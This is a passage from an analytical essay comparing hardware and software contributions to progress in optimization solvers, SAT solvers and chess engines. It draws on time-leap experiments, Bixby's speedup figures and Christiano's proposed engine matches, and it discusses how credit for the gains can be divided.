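The node counts explain the difference between mas76 and bell5. On mas76, the new solver still searches 192,719 nodes, 2.4 times fewer than the old one. Multiplying that reduction by a hardware factor of 20 gives an expected speedup of 49, close to the measured 57. The slowest new solver, running on one core, took 45 seconds, only 4.4 times faster than the old solver on the Pentium. This is about the ratio of the two computers' clock speeds.

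On bell5, the new solver searches 751 times fewer nodes. With the same hardware factor, the expected speedup is about 15,000, and the table shows 13,700. The agreement is partly luck, because the new solver's time is so short that rounding alone could put the speedup anywhere between 11,700 and 16,400.

On other instances, the node count doesn't predict the speedup well. On air05, the new solver searches slightly more nodes but is still 209 times faster, so it must process each node much more quickly. On neos-1122047, the number of nodes falls from 64 to 1, but the speedup is only 62 instead of the 1,280 one might expect. A solver does a lot of work at the first node, where it simplifies the problem, solves the first LP and adds cutting planes. If that node takes most of the time, avoiding the other 63 saves little time. Additional cores don't help much either, because there are no other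 nodes for them to share.

A single row may also partly reflect chance, because listing a MIP's constraints in a different order can greatly change the running time. Koch and colleagues took each instance that both generations could solve, reshuffled it ten times, and measured how much the number of nodes varied. By their measure, node counts varied half as much for the new solvers on one core as for the old ones, so a result from a single ordering is less reliable for an old solver than for a new one.

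### The missing combination

The study covers three of the four combinations of solver and computer. It omits new solvers on old computers because no current version of the commercial solvers runs on a 32-bit machine like the Pentium III. The old solvers also failed to run on one of the group's newer systems.

The three known combinations are enough to calculate the total gain on one instance. If T(old, new) is the time the old solver takes on the new computer, and so on, then

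T(old, old) / T(new, new) = [T(old, old) / T(old, new)] × [T(old, new) / T(new, new)].

The first bracket is the hardware factor with the old solver, and the second is the software factor on the new computer. Their product is exactly the total speedup because T(old, new) cancels.

Multiplying the hardware and software speedups gives the total speedup only if both come from the same instance. Koch and colleagues measured the hardware speedup on 49 LPs, which have no whole-number variables, and the MIP software speedup on 105 MIPs. Their total of 1,000 therefore assumes that the two factors are independent, so that a modern computer speeds up a MIP solver by a factor of 20 however much the software has improved. The table allows a rough check because it lists nine instances on which the total speedup was measured directly. The geometric mean of those speedups is about 565, the same order of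 magnitude as 1,000, but nine hand-picked instances are not enough to test the assumption reliably.

Predicting the result of the swap also requires assuming that the new solvers have the same advantage over the old ones on both computers. Suppose an old solver needs 1,000 seconds for a typical problem on the Pentium III.

| Type of problem | Old-on-new | New-on-old (estimated) | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
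| LP | 1,000 / 20 = 50 s | 1,000 / 9 = 111 s | Old-on-new, by 2.2 |
| MIP | 1,000 / 20 = 50 s | 1,000 / 50 = 20 s | New-on-old, by 2.5 |

For LP, old solvers on a new computer would be faster than new solvers on an old one by a small margin. For MIP, they would be slower, also by a small margin. The LP result is uncertain because the hardware factor on a busy machine was 9.5, close to the software factor of 9. The MIP result could also reverse, because on the Pentium III the new solvers would have one core instead of eight, far less memory, and none of the newer processor instructions. If this slowed them by more than a factor of 2.5, the old solvers on the new computer would be faster.

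The outcome would vary widely between instances. If the i7 is 20 times faster than the Pentium, software contributed more than hardware wherever the total speedup exceeds 400 (20 × 20), as it does on four of the nine instances in the table. On bell5, the new solver would take about 0.6 seconds on the Pentium, compared with 21 seconds for the old solver on the i7. But on nw04, the new solver would need about 32 seconds on the Pentium, while the old one took only about two on the i7.

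A time-leap experiment scored by the number of instances solved would probably favor software much more clearly. With a day for each of the 240 benchmark instances, the old solvers on the i7 solve at most 91. The new solvers take an average of 104 seconds on the other 149, which would become 35 minutes on a computer 20 times slower. Even if they had made perfect use of all eight cores, so that the Pentium was 160 times slower, the average would be 4.6 hours, still well within a day. The main doubt is whether the larger problems would fit in the Pentium's memory.

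### Bixby's multiplied factors

Researchers in this field have long multiplied software speedups by hardware speedups. Cook (2012), in *Moore's law squared*, quotes Bixby, who said in 2002 that linear programming had become six orders of magnitude faster, with three orders from machines and three from algorithms. Bixby wrote that a model that would have taken a year to solve a decade earlier could be solved in less than 30 seconds by then.

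Bixby updated the figures two years later. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004, LP algorithms became 3,300 times faster and machines 1,600 times faster, for a combined speedup of 5.28 million. For each model, he took the fastest of three methods, which resembles a virtual best solver made from a single product. Gurobi's *Mathematical optimization past present and future part 2* attributes a gain of five million to LP algorithms alone, although that number includes the 1,600-fold speedup from machines.

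Bixby's *1000X MIP Tricks* (2012) multiplied a 475,000-fold software speedup for mixed-integer programming (MIP) since 1991 by a 2,000-fold machine speedup to get a combined speedup of about a billion.

| Source | Problem | Period | Software factor | Hardware factor | Product | Software ÷ hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby | LP | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 5.3 million | 2.1 |
| Koch and colleagues | LP | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 180 | 0.45 |
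| Bixby | MIP | 1991–2012 | 475,000 | 2,000 | about 1 billion | 240 |
| Koch and colleagues | MIP | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.5 |

Progress in LP slowed down. Bixby's figures imply that algorithms improved by about 66% a year and machines by 59%, while those of Koch and colleagues imply 12% and 16%. In his 2015 talk, Bixby said that LP algorithms had improved little since 2004. The second hardware figure is lower partly because an old program can use only one core of a modern processor.

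The gap between the two MIP software factors, 475,000 and 50, is too large for a slowdown to explain. One reason is that Bixby's period includes the late 1990s, when CPLEX adopted a backlog of ideas from the theoretical literature in a single release. Another is that Bixby compared each version of a solver with the next and multiplied the gains, which gives a speedup of 29,530 for CPLEX from 1991 to 2007. Koch and colleagues cite Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last of those versions, which found an average speedup of only 67.9.

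Lodi's number is too low, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the models within the 30,000-second time limit, compared with 67% for the 2007 version, so most of the 1991 version's true running times are missing. Bixby's product may be too high, because it multiplies average gains that may have come from different models. If one release speeds up airline models tenfold and the next speeds up factory models tenfold, no model has become a hundred times faster. The same caution applies to a chart by Bixby in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), which puts the MIP codes of 2019 at 3.5 million times the speed of those of 1990 on equal hardware.

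Bixby also ran an old solver on a newer computer at least once. In November 2002 he started the first version of CPLEX, from 1988, on a 2 GHz Pentium 4 to solve a production-planning LP with 1.6 million variables. It finished after 29.8 days. On the same computer, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, a speedup of 43,500 over the original. All three used the simplex method, which dates from 1947. The test covered only one very large LP, and its speedup is 13 times Bixby's average.

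### What has changed since 2020?

Solvers have kept improving, though most of the recent figures for commercial ones come from the companies that sell them. FICO's fact sheet for Xpress advertises a MIP speedup of up to 5.7 between the versions of March 2020 and October 2025. "Up to" suggests that 5.7 is the best case, so it can't be used to update the average of 50. Gurobi's *Unmatched Performance* gives a factor of 84 for MIP since version 1.1. In a published comparison of its versions, Gurobi ran them all on one four-core computer and measured the speedup on 696 models in a bracket above 100 seconds, which leaves out the easy ones.

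Independent comparisons of the leading products have become harder to find. *Latest Progress in Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2025) refers readers to an account of how CPLEX, Xpress and Gurobi were eliminated from Mittelmann's benchmarks. A successor to the study by Koch and colleagues would need its own copies of those solvers. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as an earlier review of LP and MIP solvers and adds several newer solvers from companies based in China. Some of these solvers now rank near the top of Mittelmann's tables.

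Open-source solvers are easier to check. *Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2023) compares two successive versions of SCIP on 1,708 MIPs. The newer version solved 1,478, compared with 1,445 for the older one, and was 1.17 times faster overall. On the instances that both solved, the gain was 12%.

GAMS (2026), a company that sells modeling software, tested new versions of Xpress and the open-source solver HiGHS in November. GAMS's *Expanding the focus introducing the MIPfeas benchmark* (2026) keeps the tables from earlier rounds of a related benchmark so that readers can follow improvements in both solvers and hardware. All these tests use current computers.

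An open-source solver could supply the missing combination of a new solver on an old computer, because anyone can try to compile its source code for an old processor. Fichte and colleagues found that the modern SAT solvers they tested still compiled for 32-bit machines. Nobody appears to have published a similar run of SCIP or HiGHS on a computer from around 2001. The nine instances that Koch and colleagues timed on their Pentium III would be a good first test, since the old solvers' times are already known. The test would compare an open-source program with the best commercial solvers of 2001, so a win for the new solver on the old computer would be convincing, but a loss might only mean that the open-source program was weaker than its commercial rivals.

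## Why does the answer change with the difficulty of the task?

A better program usually saves more computing on a hard task than on an easy one, while a faster computer speeds up both by roughly the same factor. The old program on the new computer can therefore beat the new program on the old computer on easy tasks and lose to it on hard ones.

Sorting a list is a simple example. Suppose the old program uses bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighboring items and needs about n² steps to sort n items. The new program uses merge sort, which sorts small pieces and then joins them, and needs about n log₂ n steps. The new computer is 1,000 times faster.

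| Items | Steps, bubble sort | Steps, merge sort | Software factor | Faster in a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | Old-on-new, by 10 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 | New-on-old, by 50 |
| 1 billion | 10^18 | 30 billion | 33 million | New-on-old, by 33,000 |

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) makes calculations of this kind for 110 families of algorithms, each made up of the methods for solving one problem. The problems come from 57 textbooks. The paper compares each family's average yearly improvement with that of processors on a standard speed test between 1978 and 2017.

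| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family overtakes hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion. Just under half of the families have barely improved, even for the largest problems. In some of these, the best known method may already be the best possible. Another 14% of the families improved by more than 1,000% a year. In those, a method whose number of steps grows only as a power of n typically replaced an early one whose number of steps grew exponentially with n.

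Sherry and Thompson counted steps in the worst case, so their method would miss most of the progress in SAT solving. Clause learning made many practical formulas far easier to solve, but some formulas still force such a solver to take exponentially many steps. A formula's size is also a poor guide to its difficulty, since a small formula can be harder than a large one. For solvers and chess engines, it is more useful to ask what level of performance a program has to reach.

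### Which level decides a swap?

The software factor, S(L), depends on the level of performance, L, at which one compares the programs. Suppose that in the time allowed, the old computer provides one unit of computing and the new computer H units, where H is the hardware factor for the old program.

On the old computer, the new program spends its single unit and reaches some level L. By definition, the old program needs S(L) units to reach the same level, and on the new computer it has H. It therefore falls short of L if S(L) is greater than H, and passes L if S(L) is smaller. In other words, new-on-old wins exactly when

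S(L) > H, where L is the level the new program reaches on the old computer.

The only assumption is that more computing always makes the old program better. If no amount of computing would bring the old program up to L, then S(L) is infinite, and the new program on the old computer wins however fast the new computer is.

This level is higher than the old program reached on its own computer but lower than the new program reaches today. Most estimates of software progress come from modern computers, so they describe a higher level than the one that decides the swap. If the software factor grows with the level, these estimates overstate how well the new program does on the old computer. The factor does seem to grow in chess, where Kominek's node counts for Stockfish imply a factor of about 500 at one level of play and more than 8,000 at a higher one.

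A longer time limit also raises the level, because it has the same effect as moving both programs to faster computers. An experiment that allows an hour per problem may therefore have a different winner from one that allows fifteen minutes.

### Christiano's two matches

Christiano wanted to know how easy it is to improve software, as a guide to how quickly AI might improve if far more effort went into it. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he divided the progress of chess engines into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers write for the computers they have, so part of a modern engine's lead may come from methods that help only with a lot of computing power and would have been of little use to a programmer in 1995.

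To separate this adaptation from general improvement, Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one:

- The old engine runs on the hardware of its own time. How little computing does the new engine need to beat it?
- The new engine runs on the hardware of its own time. How much computing does the old engine need to beat it?

He gave a made-up example in which the new engine wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware to win. The software factor is then 100 at the old engine's level and 10,000 at the new engine's level. The factor of 100 measures how much better programs have become at the task the old engine's programmers were working on. The additional factor of 100 at the new engine's level comes from adapting programs to bigger computers.

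The level that decides a swap lies between the levels of these two matches. If the software factor rises steadily from 100 to 10,000, new-on-old is certain to win when the new computer is less than 100 times faster, and certain to lose when it is more than 10,000 times faster. For hardware factors in between, the swap has to be played because the two matches do not show which side would win.

The match at the old level may understate what programmers could have achieved, because few still try to get the best play out of a very slow computer. Christiano therefore wanted to use whichever modern engine plays best on tiny machines, even if another is stronger on a modern computer. He also suggested checking the results against a third engine, since a match between two programs can mislead. He offered $10,000 for a clean and convincing version of the experiment.

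#### Fritz and Stockfish 8

Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* quotes a comparison that Christiano reported in December 2021, based on hippke's data. The old engine was the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship, and the new one was Stockfish 8. Christiano avoided later versions of Stockfish to exclude the computing used to train a neural network.

A team could have won the 1995 championship while spending about 1/50 as much on computing as the winner if it had modern software, or far less than 1/1,000 as much if it had modern hardware. Christiano wrote that, by this measure, software progress seems several times less important than hardware progress. But he came to the opposite conclusion for performance at the 2015 level, because the old methods basically cannot reach it with any amount of computing.

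Christiano did not think either level gives the correct answer in general. The 1995 level shows the advantage a team would have had by going back in time with twenty years of progress in chess programming. The team could have matched the leader on a fiftieth of the budget, which is a large but finite advantage. To understand why computers now play as well as they do, one has to look at the modern level.

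The speeds in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* support Christiano's hardware figure. A 2021 AMD processor ran Stockfish about 11,500 times as fast as a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, but it has 16 cores, so each core is only about 720 times as fast as the Pentium. Christiano's figure concerns spending, and a chip with fewer cores costs less. But in a swap, a 1995 engine that runs on one core would run closer to 720 times as fast.

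The comparison therefore doesn't settle how the swap between these two engines would turn out, because the software factor is about 50 at Fritz's level, well below 720, but practically unlimited at the modern level. The outcome depends on the level that Stockfish 8 reaches on the Pentium, which is 2980 on hippke's ladder of ratings at 22.5 seconds a move.

Rebel 6, a program of similar age to Fritz, was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. It would need to gain 565 points on the modern core to draw level. A speedup of 720 times is about 9.5 doublings, so each would need to add about 60 Elo. The chess programmers who argued about Crafty mostly valued a doubling at between 50 and 80 points, so either side could win. The estimate is also rough because the two ratings may not be on the same scale.

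#### Why old programs stop improving

Mark Xu, another participant in the discussion that Alexander quotes, suggested why the software factor grows. He thinks each algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range within which more computing improves its performance. Above that range, more computing helps little. New algorithms have a wider range and also get more out of each unit of computing.

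Knuth's backtracking SAT solver finished no more formulas on the 2019 computer than on the 1999 Pentium III, so the older computer already had all the speed the solver could use.

Xu also supposed that old and new algorithms perform similarly within the old algorithm's range. He gave an example from the game of Go, but said he did not know whether it was true. Software mattered more than that in the experiments. Modern chess engines needed only a fiftieth of Fritz's computing to play at its level. On the 1999 computer, the new SAT solvers finished more than twice as many formulas as the old ones.

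Vanessa Kosoy doubted that a single relation between computing and performance can describe such different methods. She asked whether alpha-beta search, with any reasonable advantage in computing, could match AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players. If it could not, the software factor would have no useful value at AlphaGo's level, much as it has none for Fritz at the 2015 level.

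### Time limits and unsolved problems

The same difficulty affects solvers, because the old ones cannot solve some problems. Koch and colleagues review older studies of CPLEX that found much larger speedups on hard problems than on average.

| Versions of CPLEX | Problem | Average speedup | Speedup on hard instances | Which instances count as hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2001 | LP | 2.3 | over 20 | More than 500,000 rows |
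| 1997 to 2002 | MIP | 12 | 528 | Over 27 hours with the old version |
| 2002 to 2012 | MIP | 4.7 | up to 78.6 | Challenging for the old version |

Selecting problems that were slow for the old version exaggerates the difference somewhat. A MIP's running time depends partly on chance, so the slow group includes problems that the old version just happened to solve slowly. The new version would look better on those even if it were no better overall. The LP row does not have this bias because a model's size does not depend on how well a solver handled it.

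The solvers in such comparisons usually finish, but when the old solver fails, the experimenter must either leave the problem out or enter a made-up running time. Common choices are the time limit itself, or ten or a hundred times the limit as a penalty, which researchers call a PAR10 or PAR100 score. Koch and colleagues tried all three on the 2017 MIPLIB benchmark, and the average speedup from old to new solvers changed as follows.

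| Time entered for an unsolved instance | Limit of 1 hour | Limit of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

All six numbers describe the same solvers on the same computer. A small example shows how they can differ so much. Suppose the new solver solves each of two problems in 10 seconds, while the old one takes 100 seconds for the first and never finishes the second. The speedup on the first problem is 10. With a limit of one hour, the speedup on the second counts as 360, and the geometric mean of the two is 60. With a limit of 24 hours, the second speedup counts as 8,640 and the mean rises to 294. Counting the unfinished run as ten times the 24-hour limit raises the mean to 930.

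The experimenter learned by waiting the extra 23 hours that the old solver needs more than a day for the second problem. Adding the penalty more than tripled the speedup without providing any information about either solver.

If the old solver alone fails on a share u of the problems, entering a time ten times as long for each failure multiplies the geometric mean speedup by 10^u. In the 24-hour column, each tenfold increase multiplies the speedup by about 4.9, or 10^0.69, which is what we would expect if the old solvers alone had failed on 69% of the problems. Koch and colleagues report a slightly lower share for the benchmark, 62%, perhaps because they left out the easiest problems when they calculated speedups.

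The same share also explains the effect of the time limit. Multiplying the time entered for 69% of the problems by 24 should raise the average by a factor of 24^0.69, or about 9. The average actually rose from 37 to 335, also a factor of about 9, so nearly all of the increase comes from the times entered for unsolved problems.

The speedup of 50 that Koch and colleagues report avoids this difficulty. It resembles the result of Christiano's match at the old engine's level, because it covers only problems that the old solvers could finish. The old solvers might need two days or a million years for the others.

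All six numbers in the table are larger than the hardware factor of 20, so on this benchmark software gave a larger speedup than hardware under every scoring rule. Its lead ranges from a factor of about 2 to a factor of 400. A collection of easier problems could reverse the result. On nw04, an airline problem that was already easy in 2001, the old and new solvers took about the same time on the modern computer.

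### Dividing the credit

If all four combinations of old and new solvers and computers have been run, one can calculate what percentage of the improvement came from hardware and what percentage came from software. However, these percentages depend on which change is counted first.

The 2020 version of the SAT experiment has convenient numbers for showing this, although wrong answers make it unreliable as a measurement. According to the table by Fichte and colleagues, the virtual best solvers finished this many of the 200 formulas:

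| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Old solvers** | 87 | 124 |
| **New solvers** | 124 | 198 |

Changing only the computer adds 37 solved formulas, and changing only the solvers also adds 37. Changing both adds 111, which is 37 more than the two separate gains combined. A third of the total gain therefore appears only when the new solvers run on the new computer.

If we count the hardware first, it gets credit for the increase from 87 to 124 solved formulas, and software gets credit for the increase from 124 to 198, or 67% of the total gain. If we count the software first, it gets only 33%. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in which change gets credit for the 37 formulas that required both.

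The next table repeats the calculation for the team averages and for the revised experiment.

| Score | Old, old | Old-on-new | New-on-old | New, new | Software share, software first | Software share, hardware first | Mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, virtual best | 87 | 124 | 124 | 198 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 2020, average | 52.7 | 80 | 93.7 | 191 | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| Revised, virtual best | 53 | 134 | 124 | 198 | 49% | 44% | 47% |
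| Revised, average | 41.3 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 186.3 | 35% | 66% | 51% |

Averaging the two orders is a reasonable convention. Game theorists use the same method, called the Shapley value, to divide a joint profit between partners. But it splits the shared gain in half, and nothing in the experiment shows that half is right. The four means lie between 47% and 55%, while the shares they average range from 30% to 80%.

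In the revised virtual best row, the order of the two upgrades hardly matters. The separate gains, 81 for hardware and 71 for software, add up to slightly more than the total gain of 145. The new solvers on the new computer finished 198 of the 200 formulas, so there was almost no room for hardware and software to reinforce each other. They probably would have done so again on a harder set of formulas.

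Whether new solvers and new computers reinforce each other also depends on the scale. In the last row, the new computer adds 49 formulas for the old solvers and 94 for the new ones, which suggests strong reinforcement on an absolute scale. In relative terms, its effect is similar for both, roughly doubling the number of formulas from 41 to 90 and from 92 to 186. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the software share is 53% if the software is upgraded first and 48% if the hardware is. The same results therefore give a range of 5 percentage points on the logarithmic scale and 31 on the absolute one.

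People who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about how much of the progress to credit to hardware and how much to algorithms. Xu counts the extra performance that new algorithms get from bigger computers as mainly hardware progress, even though he says the algorithms "unlocked" it. One could equally credit the algorithms, since the same computers would have done little for the old ones. Christiano divides progress into three parts and names this gain separately, so he does not have to assign it to either hardware or algorithms.

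#### What the winner of a swap proves

A swap avoids the problem of the shared gain, because neither side of it combines the new program with the new computer. Call the score of the old program on the old computer A, old-on-new B, new-on-old C, and the new program on the new computer D. Measured from the old program on the old computer, the software gain is C − A and the hardware gain is B − A. The difference between them is

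(C − A) − (B − A) = C − B.

One can also start from the new program on the new computer and measure the loss from removing each improvement. Going back to the old program loses D − B, and going back to the old computer loses D − C. The difference is again C − B. If the new program on the old computer beats the old program on the new computer, the software gain was larger than the hardware gain from either starting point, and also when averaged over both orders.

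For two individual programs, any other score that ranks the results in the same order, such as a logarithm or a rating, also gives the same winner, though the margin may change. But a percentage obtained by counting the software and hardware changes one after the other can suggest the wrong winner. In the 2020 averages, new solvers on old computers won by 93.7 to 80, yet counting the software change first gives software only 30% of the credit.

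This holds only for one fixed test, with the same problems, time limit and way of combining solvers. In the revised experiment, comparing averages gives the opposite winner from comparing virtual best solvers. Each result is correct for its own test, but neither shows which side would win on harder formulas.

### Estimating the shares from historical records

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses a different method and gives computing power much more of the credit. It measures how closely performance and computing power rose together in historical records from five fields, and concludes that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement.

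| Field | Observations | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 49% |
| Weather forecasting | 18 to 22 | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 85% |

Each percentage is an R², a measure of how closely the points lie to a straight line. Computing power is the only input to the calculation, so if programs improved in the same years as computers, the calculation attributes the effects of both to computing power.

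Suppose that faster computers and better programs each added 20 Elo every year, while computing power grew at a constant rate. All the points would lie on one line, and computing power would explain 100% of the variation, even though it had caused only half of the gain. Thompson and colleagues allow for this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". The percentages can therefore include gains from better programs, which a swap separates from gains from faster computers.

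They also compared changes from one observation to the next, because two trends can look related merely because both are rising. In chess, this lowers the R² from 88% to 3% and the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in computing from 242 Elo to 93. The standard error of the lower estimate is 55, so the true value could be close to zero or near 200. Each year, computing power in chess grew by 38% and ratings rose by 37.6 points. Computing would account for about 34 of those points at 242 Elo per tenfold increase, but only 13 at 93.

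This second test may be too strict, since programmers can take years to make full use of a new computer. In Go, the estimate is much more stable, falling only from 246 points to 209.

Thompson and colleagues claim that computing power causes the improvement, and they base this mainly on tests by engineers. Weather forecasters, for instance, can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one to see whether a computer twice as fast would be worth buying. Such a test shows what more computing does for one program, but not how much the program has improved since an earlier year.

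Carl Shulman, who also took part in the discussion that Alexander quotes, pointed out that when computing and human effort grow together, records of progress can't show which contributed more. He suggested running old and new programs on old and new computers as one way to separate the two. He thought the evidence so far favored hardware, particularly if hardware gets credit for software that only became possible with faster computers.

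## When can a program not be moved fairly to a computer of another era?

Shulman's proposal assumes that old programs run on new computers and new programs run on old ones. Often they don't, or they lose something besides speed. Some old programs have been lost, and others are at a disadvantage on new computers because they leave processor cores idle. New programs are at a disadvantage on old computers that lack the memory or processor instructions they need.

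### Lost and unrunnable programs

Many old solvers have disappeared because the early SAT competitions did not require entrants to publish their source code or their binaries, the compiled programs that a processor runs. Fichte and colleagues wrote that looking for twenty-year-old code "feels like digging through a burnt library". They found only binaries of the solver siege, whose author had retired and whose source code seems to be lost.

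Siege's binaries still ran on modern Linux, but a BerkMin binary the team found in an old backup did not. Programs usually rely on a library that comes with the operating system for common tasks, such as reading files. BerkMin needed an old version of that library, which the team found in an early release of Red Hat Linux but could not add to a modern system. The team asked BerkMin's developers for the source code but got no answer.

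The experimenters later found a working BerkMin and its successor, Forklift, in *SAT Heritage* (2020), an archive by Audemard, Paulevé and Simon that aims to preserve every SAT solver of the past thirty years. Forklift solved 105 formulas. Without it, the best old solver would have been siege, with 96, and both Glucose and CaDiCaL would have beaten that score on the 1999 computer. When the best program of a period is missing, a swap understates what the old programs could do.

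Newer programs get lost too. The competition kept no binary of abcdSAT, a 2015 winner, so Biere and colleagues had to get one from its author. Researchers can get old commercial solvers only if the owners cooperate. IBM, FICO and MOSEK gave Koch and colleagues their versions from around 2001, but the old binaries failed on one of the group's newer systems.

Old chess engines can also be hard to connect to modern match software. Early versions of Fritz cannot communicate with it, and Rebel 6 needed a slow adaptor. The games in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* allowed only about two seconds a move, so even a short delay could use up much of Rebel's thinking time.

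Researchers disagree about how to preserve old solvers. *SAT Heritage* stores each one in a container, a package that includes the system files it needs. Fichte and colleagues advise against relying on containers for long-term experiments and prefer source code or binaries that need few other files. Biere and colleagues also doubt that containers will last for decades without maintenance. They instead adapt the source code to modern compilers, and expect to repeat this as compilers change.

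### Memory

A 32-bit program can address at most 4 GB of memory (2^32 bytes), so an old 32-bit solver leaves most of the memory on a 64 GB computer unused. Computers of the time had much less than 4 GB. Bixby's group used a Pentium II with 512 MB for a 1999 study, and the largest LP that computer could handle had 1.7 million variables. An LP with 29 million variables that appeared in 2008 needed about 256 GB. According to Koch and colleagues, the largest practical LP in the Xpress collection has more than 200 million variables, and a modern solver solves it in about 90 minutes.

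Neither an old solver on a new computer nor a new solver on an old computer can handle problems of that size. Time-leap experiments therefore don't measure this part of the progress in LP, which can be seen only when a new solver runs on a new computer.

Medium-sized problems can bias the result. The old program on the new computer has enough memory for a problem that needs 2 GB, but the new program on a 512 MB computer does not. Including such problems favors hardware, and leaving them out favors software. The 512 MB limit in the SAT experiment removed the new computer's advantage. But Fichte and colleagues also left out the largest recent formulas, which are among those that developers of modern solvers want to solve.

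Memory should be less of an obstacle for integer programming. The MIPLIB 2017 benchmark includes only problems with at most a million nonzero coefficients, according to the slides of Koch and colleagues' talk. At eight bytes for each coefficient and four for its position, a million coefficients take up about 12 MB. A solver needs several times as much for its working copies, and the search tree can grow far larger, but most of these problems would probably at least load on a Pentium III.

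In chess, the main difficulty is Stockfish's neural network. In the discussion of hammerklavier's tests, Nickolas Reynolds suggested shrinking the network to suit older hardware, since most of its size is in the first layer. A smaller network might well be the best chess software an old computer could run. But someone would first have to design and train it, so the experiment would no longer involve moving an existing program.

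### Processor features

Old programs benefit automatically from only some of the improvements in processors. The table is based on a list by Koch and colleagues.

| Improvement since 2001 | Effect on an unchanged old program | What it takes to benefit fully |
|---|---|---|
| Higher clock speed, faster memory | Runs faster | Nothing |
| More efficient handling of instructions | Gains something | Recompiling |
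| New instructions | None | Recompiling or handwritten code |
| 64-bit processing | None | Recompiling and some rewriting |
| Several cores | Almost none | Redesigning the algorithm |

The new instructions include vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A modern processor can add four pairs of eight-byte numbers in one step, while a Pentium III adds them one pair at a time.

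An old program runs on a new processor without using the new instructions. A new program that relies on them crashes on an old processor, which doesn't recognize them. Programmers can avoid this by compiling the program for the old processor, but they need the source code, which the makers of commercial MIP solvers do not publish.

Operating systems have the same problem. Fichte and colleagues ran Debian 10, a version of Linux from 2019, on their Pentium III. According to Debian's *Issues to be aware of for trixie*, version 13 has no kernel or installer for 32-bit PCs. Its remaining 32-bit software is for running old programs on 64-bit processors and requires SSE2 vector instructions, which the Pentium III lacks. Debian still supports old programs on new computers, but not new programs on computers as old as the Pentium III. The Linux kernel has also dropped support for the 486, according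 to Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.1 Drops 486 and AMD Elan CPU Support*. An experimenter can still install older releases, but newer programs may not run on them.

The extra cores of a modern computer help an old solver if the experiment measures total work done, but not if it measures the time to solve one problem. An old solver working on one problem leaves seven of eight cores idle. A company with hundreds of separate problems could run a copy of the solver on each core. The copies would slow one another down because they share the path to memory, but even if each core were only 9.5 times as fast as the Pentium III, as on the busy i7, eight cores would do about 76 times as much work.

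That is more than the factor of 50 by which MIP software improved. The old solvers on the new computer might therefore finish a large batch of MIPs sooner, even if the new solvers on the old computer would solve any single MIP faster. This is a rough estimate, because it applies a speed measured on LPs to MIPs.

Running many solvers at once can also distort a test. Fichte and colleagues found that, on AMD processors with 64 cores each, the number of formulas solved depended on whether they used 8 or 32 cores. In their main experiment, they ran no more solvers at a time than the processor had memory channels.

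Even new programs do not always benefit from more cores. GAMS tested two parallel MIP solvers with their developers and found that running more than ten copies of the search side by side did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

### Is a better compiler hardware or software progress?

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular processor. A modern compiler may make an old program faster without any change to its method. Neither the solver's developers nor the processor's makers produced this gain, so it does not clearly count as progress in either solvers or computers.

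Fichte and colleagues thought it fair to count progress in operating systems and compilers as software progress, so they gave the new solvers on the 1999 computer a modern operating system and compiler. They also had little choice, because they could no longer obtain Linux systems from the period, and such systems lack the drivers for a modern computer.

Both computers ran a modern version of Linux, so the experiment leaves out most of the progress in operating systems. Not all the old solvers benefited from modern compilers, because the team had siege and Forklift only as binaries compiled years earlier. If a modern compiler would have made them faster, the result slightly understates what the old solvers could do on the new computer.

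The size of this effect is uncertain. The network code in CPLEX ran no faster in the newer version, but that code depends heavily on memory speed, which a compiler can do little about. Chess engines may gain more. The recompiled Crafty sped up more than twice as much as Rebel, though this was partly due to Crafty's 64-bit design.

Recompiling an old program can also make it perform worse. When Fichte and colleagues compiled old solvers for 64-bit systems, the solvers often crashed or solved fewer formulas. The team suspected careless memory management or assumptions about the size of data. For example, a program that stores a memory address in four bytes would lose half of a 64-bit address. The team therefore compiled these solvers as 32-bit programs, which modern Linux can still run.

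Biere and colleagues repaired the code instead, which raises the question of how much repair is fair. Boehm1, the winner of the 1992 competition, could not read today's standard format or formulas with more than 1,000 variables, so they rewrote the part that reads the input. They considered giving it a larger stack, an area of working memory, which would have prevented some of its errors, but kept the default. Because the repaired Boehm1 can attempt formulas that the original could not read, its results show what its method can do rather than what its users could do in 1992.

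### Slowing down a modern computer

Many chess experiments imitate an old computer by giving an engine less time, or fewer nodes, on a modern one. Cutting the time by a factor of 20 amounts to slowing every part of the computer equally. But some parts have improved more than others, so no single factor can reproduce an old machine.

Koch and colleagues measured times for CPLEX 7 that show how large the error can be. The table estimates the times on their Pentium III by multiplying those on the idle i7 by 20, the average hardware factor.

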